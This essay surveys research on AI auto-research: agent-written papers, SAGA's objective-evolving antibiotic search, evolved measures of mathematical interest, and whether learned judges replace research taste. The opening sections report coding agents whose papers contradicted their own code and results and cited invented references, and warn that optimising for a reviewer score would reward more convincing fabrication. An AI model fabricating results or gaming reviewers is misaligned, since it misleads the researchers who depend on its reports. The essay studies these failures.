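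In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether papers written by AI agents are as good as automated reviewers suggest. They had three commercial coding agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each. One automated reviewer read only the manuscripts. Three AI agents then reviewed the papers with access to the code and experiment logs, and the researchers inspected everything themselves.

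| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that didn't match their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Judged by their manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers looked about as good as an average human submission to a leading machine-learning conference, which would have scored 5.42. After inspecting the files, the researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of such a conference. The agents used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

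The manuscript reviewer was also poor at judging papers written by humans. It favoured accepting 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted, but also 52% of those that the conference had rejected. If the conference would accept 32 of 100 submissions, the reviewer would pass about 24 of those 32 and 35 of the other 68. Treating the conference's decisions as correct, good papers would make up only 41% of those the reviewer passed, up from 32% of all submissions.

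A search that selected papers by this reviewer's score would be even less reliable, because the reviewer can't tell whether the agents ran the experiments. Kimi Code fabricated the most and still scored lowest, so fabrication alone doesn't earn high scores. But nobody had optimised these agents for the reviewer's score, and a search that did would favour agents that fabricated more convincingly. Giving the reviewer the code and logs partly fixes this, though Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that those reviews were still more generous than human ones.

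Later systems have tried to catch such problems sooner. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system that has its ideas cross-reviewed and can stop an experiment when the measurements look unreliable. In one comparison it had 5 recorded problems, while other systems had 11 to 27. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) instead compares agents' work with what human researchers did from the same starting point, and reports that agents often missed the key decisions behind 152 leading conference papers. This shows that the agents work differently from people, though their different decisions aren't always worse.

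### A search that revises its own objectives

In all these systems, people fix the judge before the search begins. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, describe a system called SAGA that changes its objectives during the search. They argue that scientists rarely know the right objectives at the start, and usually revise their first set after seeing what an optimiser does with it.

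One of their tasks was to design a new antibiotic against the bacterium *E. coli*. In the fully automatic mode, the process went as follows:

1. The researchers described the goal in words and supplied starting objectives, including high predicted activity against the bacteria and low predicted toxicity to people.
2. An evolutionary search, with a language model proposing the molecules, looked for candidates that scored well.
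3. An analysis agent examined the results. It noticed that molecules with high predicted activity tended to look less like usable drugs, and that many contained chemical groups which the body breaks down quickly.
4. A planning agent responded with two new objectives, metabolic stability and a stricter measure of resemblance to known drugs.
5. A programming agent searched for suitable methods and wrote code to score the new objectives. When it can't compute an objective reliably, it asks the planner for another.
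6. The search ran again with the enlarged set of objectives.

SAGA multiplied the separate scores in this task, so one excellent property couldn't make up for a serious weakness. With two scores, for example, a molecule with 0.9 for activity and 0.1 for stability gets 0.09, while one with 0.6 for both gets 0.36. Without revised objectives, the same search favored high predicted activity and produced molecules that were less drug-like.

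SAGA's new objectives had to serve a written goal that the researchers kept fixed. The researchers also chose evaluation measures beforehand and hid them from the system during the run. They then made 28 of the molecules and tested them on bacteria. Four stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria easier to penetrate. One of the four showed little toxicity to human cells at its effective dose, but Du and colleagues say it still needs to be more potent.

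The laboratory result is valuable because a molecule's effect on bacteria doesn't depend on how well its scoring function was written. But Du and colleagues didn't also test molecules from the fixed-objective search, so the laboratory work can't show how much revising the objectives helped. The researchers' instructions had also asked for molecules that were safe, new and practical to make. SAGA worked out how to measure parts of that goal, which is a real part of formulating a problem, but people decided that antibiotics were worth pursuing. For now, SAGA also needs objectives that a computer can calculate.

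#### Evolving a measure of mathematical interest

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to problem choice. Its system starts with a few definitions, combines them into new concepts and conjectures, and tries to prove the conjectures. The possibilities multiply so quickly that the system needs a way to select which concepts to develop. The researchers used evolutionary search to write programs that score how interesting a concept is. They tested two versions of the search, one much like FunSearch and another, called EvoAbstract, that also saves useful pieces of code for later programs.

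They judged each program by letting it guide a 60-second exploration and counting how many items it rediscovered from a fixed list. The number theory list had 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. A similar list for finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements, had 67.

| Measure of interest | Number theory, starting from basic arithmetic | Finite fields |
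|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Hand-written novelty measure | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Best hand-written measure, which favours simple concepts | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Best of 64 programs written directly by GPT-4o | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch version | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The evolved measures found two to three times as many items as the best hand-written measure and led the system to concepts such as powers and prime numbers. Rewarding novelty was barely better than choosing at random. So selection without foresight can produce a useful measure of which concepts to develop, provided there is a way to score the measure.

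The explorations were scored against a textbook, whose contents generations of mathematicians had already judged interesting. An exploration would have earned no points for finding a beautiful new theory. The evolved measure could be used in a field without a textbook, but somebody would have to check whether the concepts it scored highly were still worthwhile. Even in number theory the measures had flaws. They gave equality too high a score, which led the system to produce many empty statements.

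### Does a learned judge remove taste or move it?

A critic can argue from these experiments that search will always need taste, and that each new layer of automation only moves the taste somewhere else. A search needs a judge to choose between candidates, and the judge needs a standard. If a second system writes that standard, that system's work needs a standard too. For SAGA's objectives it is the researchers' goal, and for the evolved measures of interest it is a textbook.

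This is right about where the standards came from in every system described here, but people didn't always have to supply the same amount of taste. A chemist who writes every scoring function has to foresee many ways a molecule could fail. SAGA's users still had to describe a goal, but they had less to foresee because the system found some of the failures itself.

The chain of standards can end with a fact, such as whether the bacteria grow. People still have to care about that fact, but wanting to cure infections takes much less research taste than knowing which molecule to try next.

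The argument also applies to people. If a standard learned from others doesn't count as taste, few scientists have taste, because young scientists learn their standards from supervisors, reviewers and the papers that others admire.

A further reply is that a system can apply a standard of taste without being a chooser with plans. Gong and colleagues argue that scientific taste is partly a property of institutions. Their experts hardly agreed on individual pitches, yet thousands of editorial decisions contained a pattern that a small model could learn. Tong and colleagues similarly cite the philosopher David Hume, who held that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. A model that has learned such a pattern reads a pitch and returns a label, and it has no project of its own that depends on the answer.

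This reply matters for the worry about AI systems with broad, long-term goals. It is convincing for a judge on its own, but less so once the judge steers a search. Tong and colleagues' judge predicts future citations, and their generator learns to propose ideas that should earn them. Together they pick research directions based on predicted results, which makes them goal-directed in a narrow sense. They choose one idea at a time and don't plan a research programme, but someone could connect the same judge to an agent that plans one.

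Editors accepted papers, and scientists cited them, partly because of where they thought the work would lead. A judge trained on those decisions reuses that foresight without making new forecasts, which is enough while the future resembles the past. The management judge trained on older articles shows how the standard becomes outdated, and keeping it current requires a steady supply of new human decisions. If journals began to follow the judge's recommendations, those decisions would increasingly reflect its output, and retraining on them would reinforce its mistakes.

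A harder test would be to train a judge only on papers published before a field changed, then ask it to rate early work that most people ignored at the time but later came to value. Tong and colleagues' test on later papers covers only the following year, when most fashions are still the same. A judge that picked out the neglected work without also approving most of the ideas that were rightly ignored would have learned more than its trainers' preferences.
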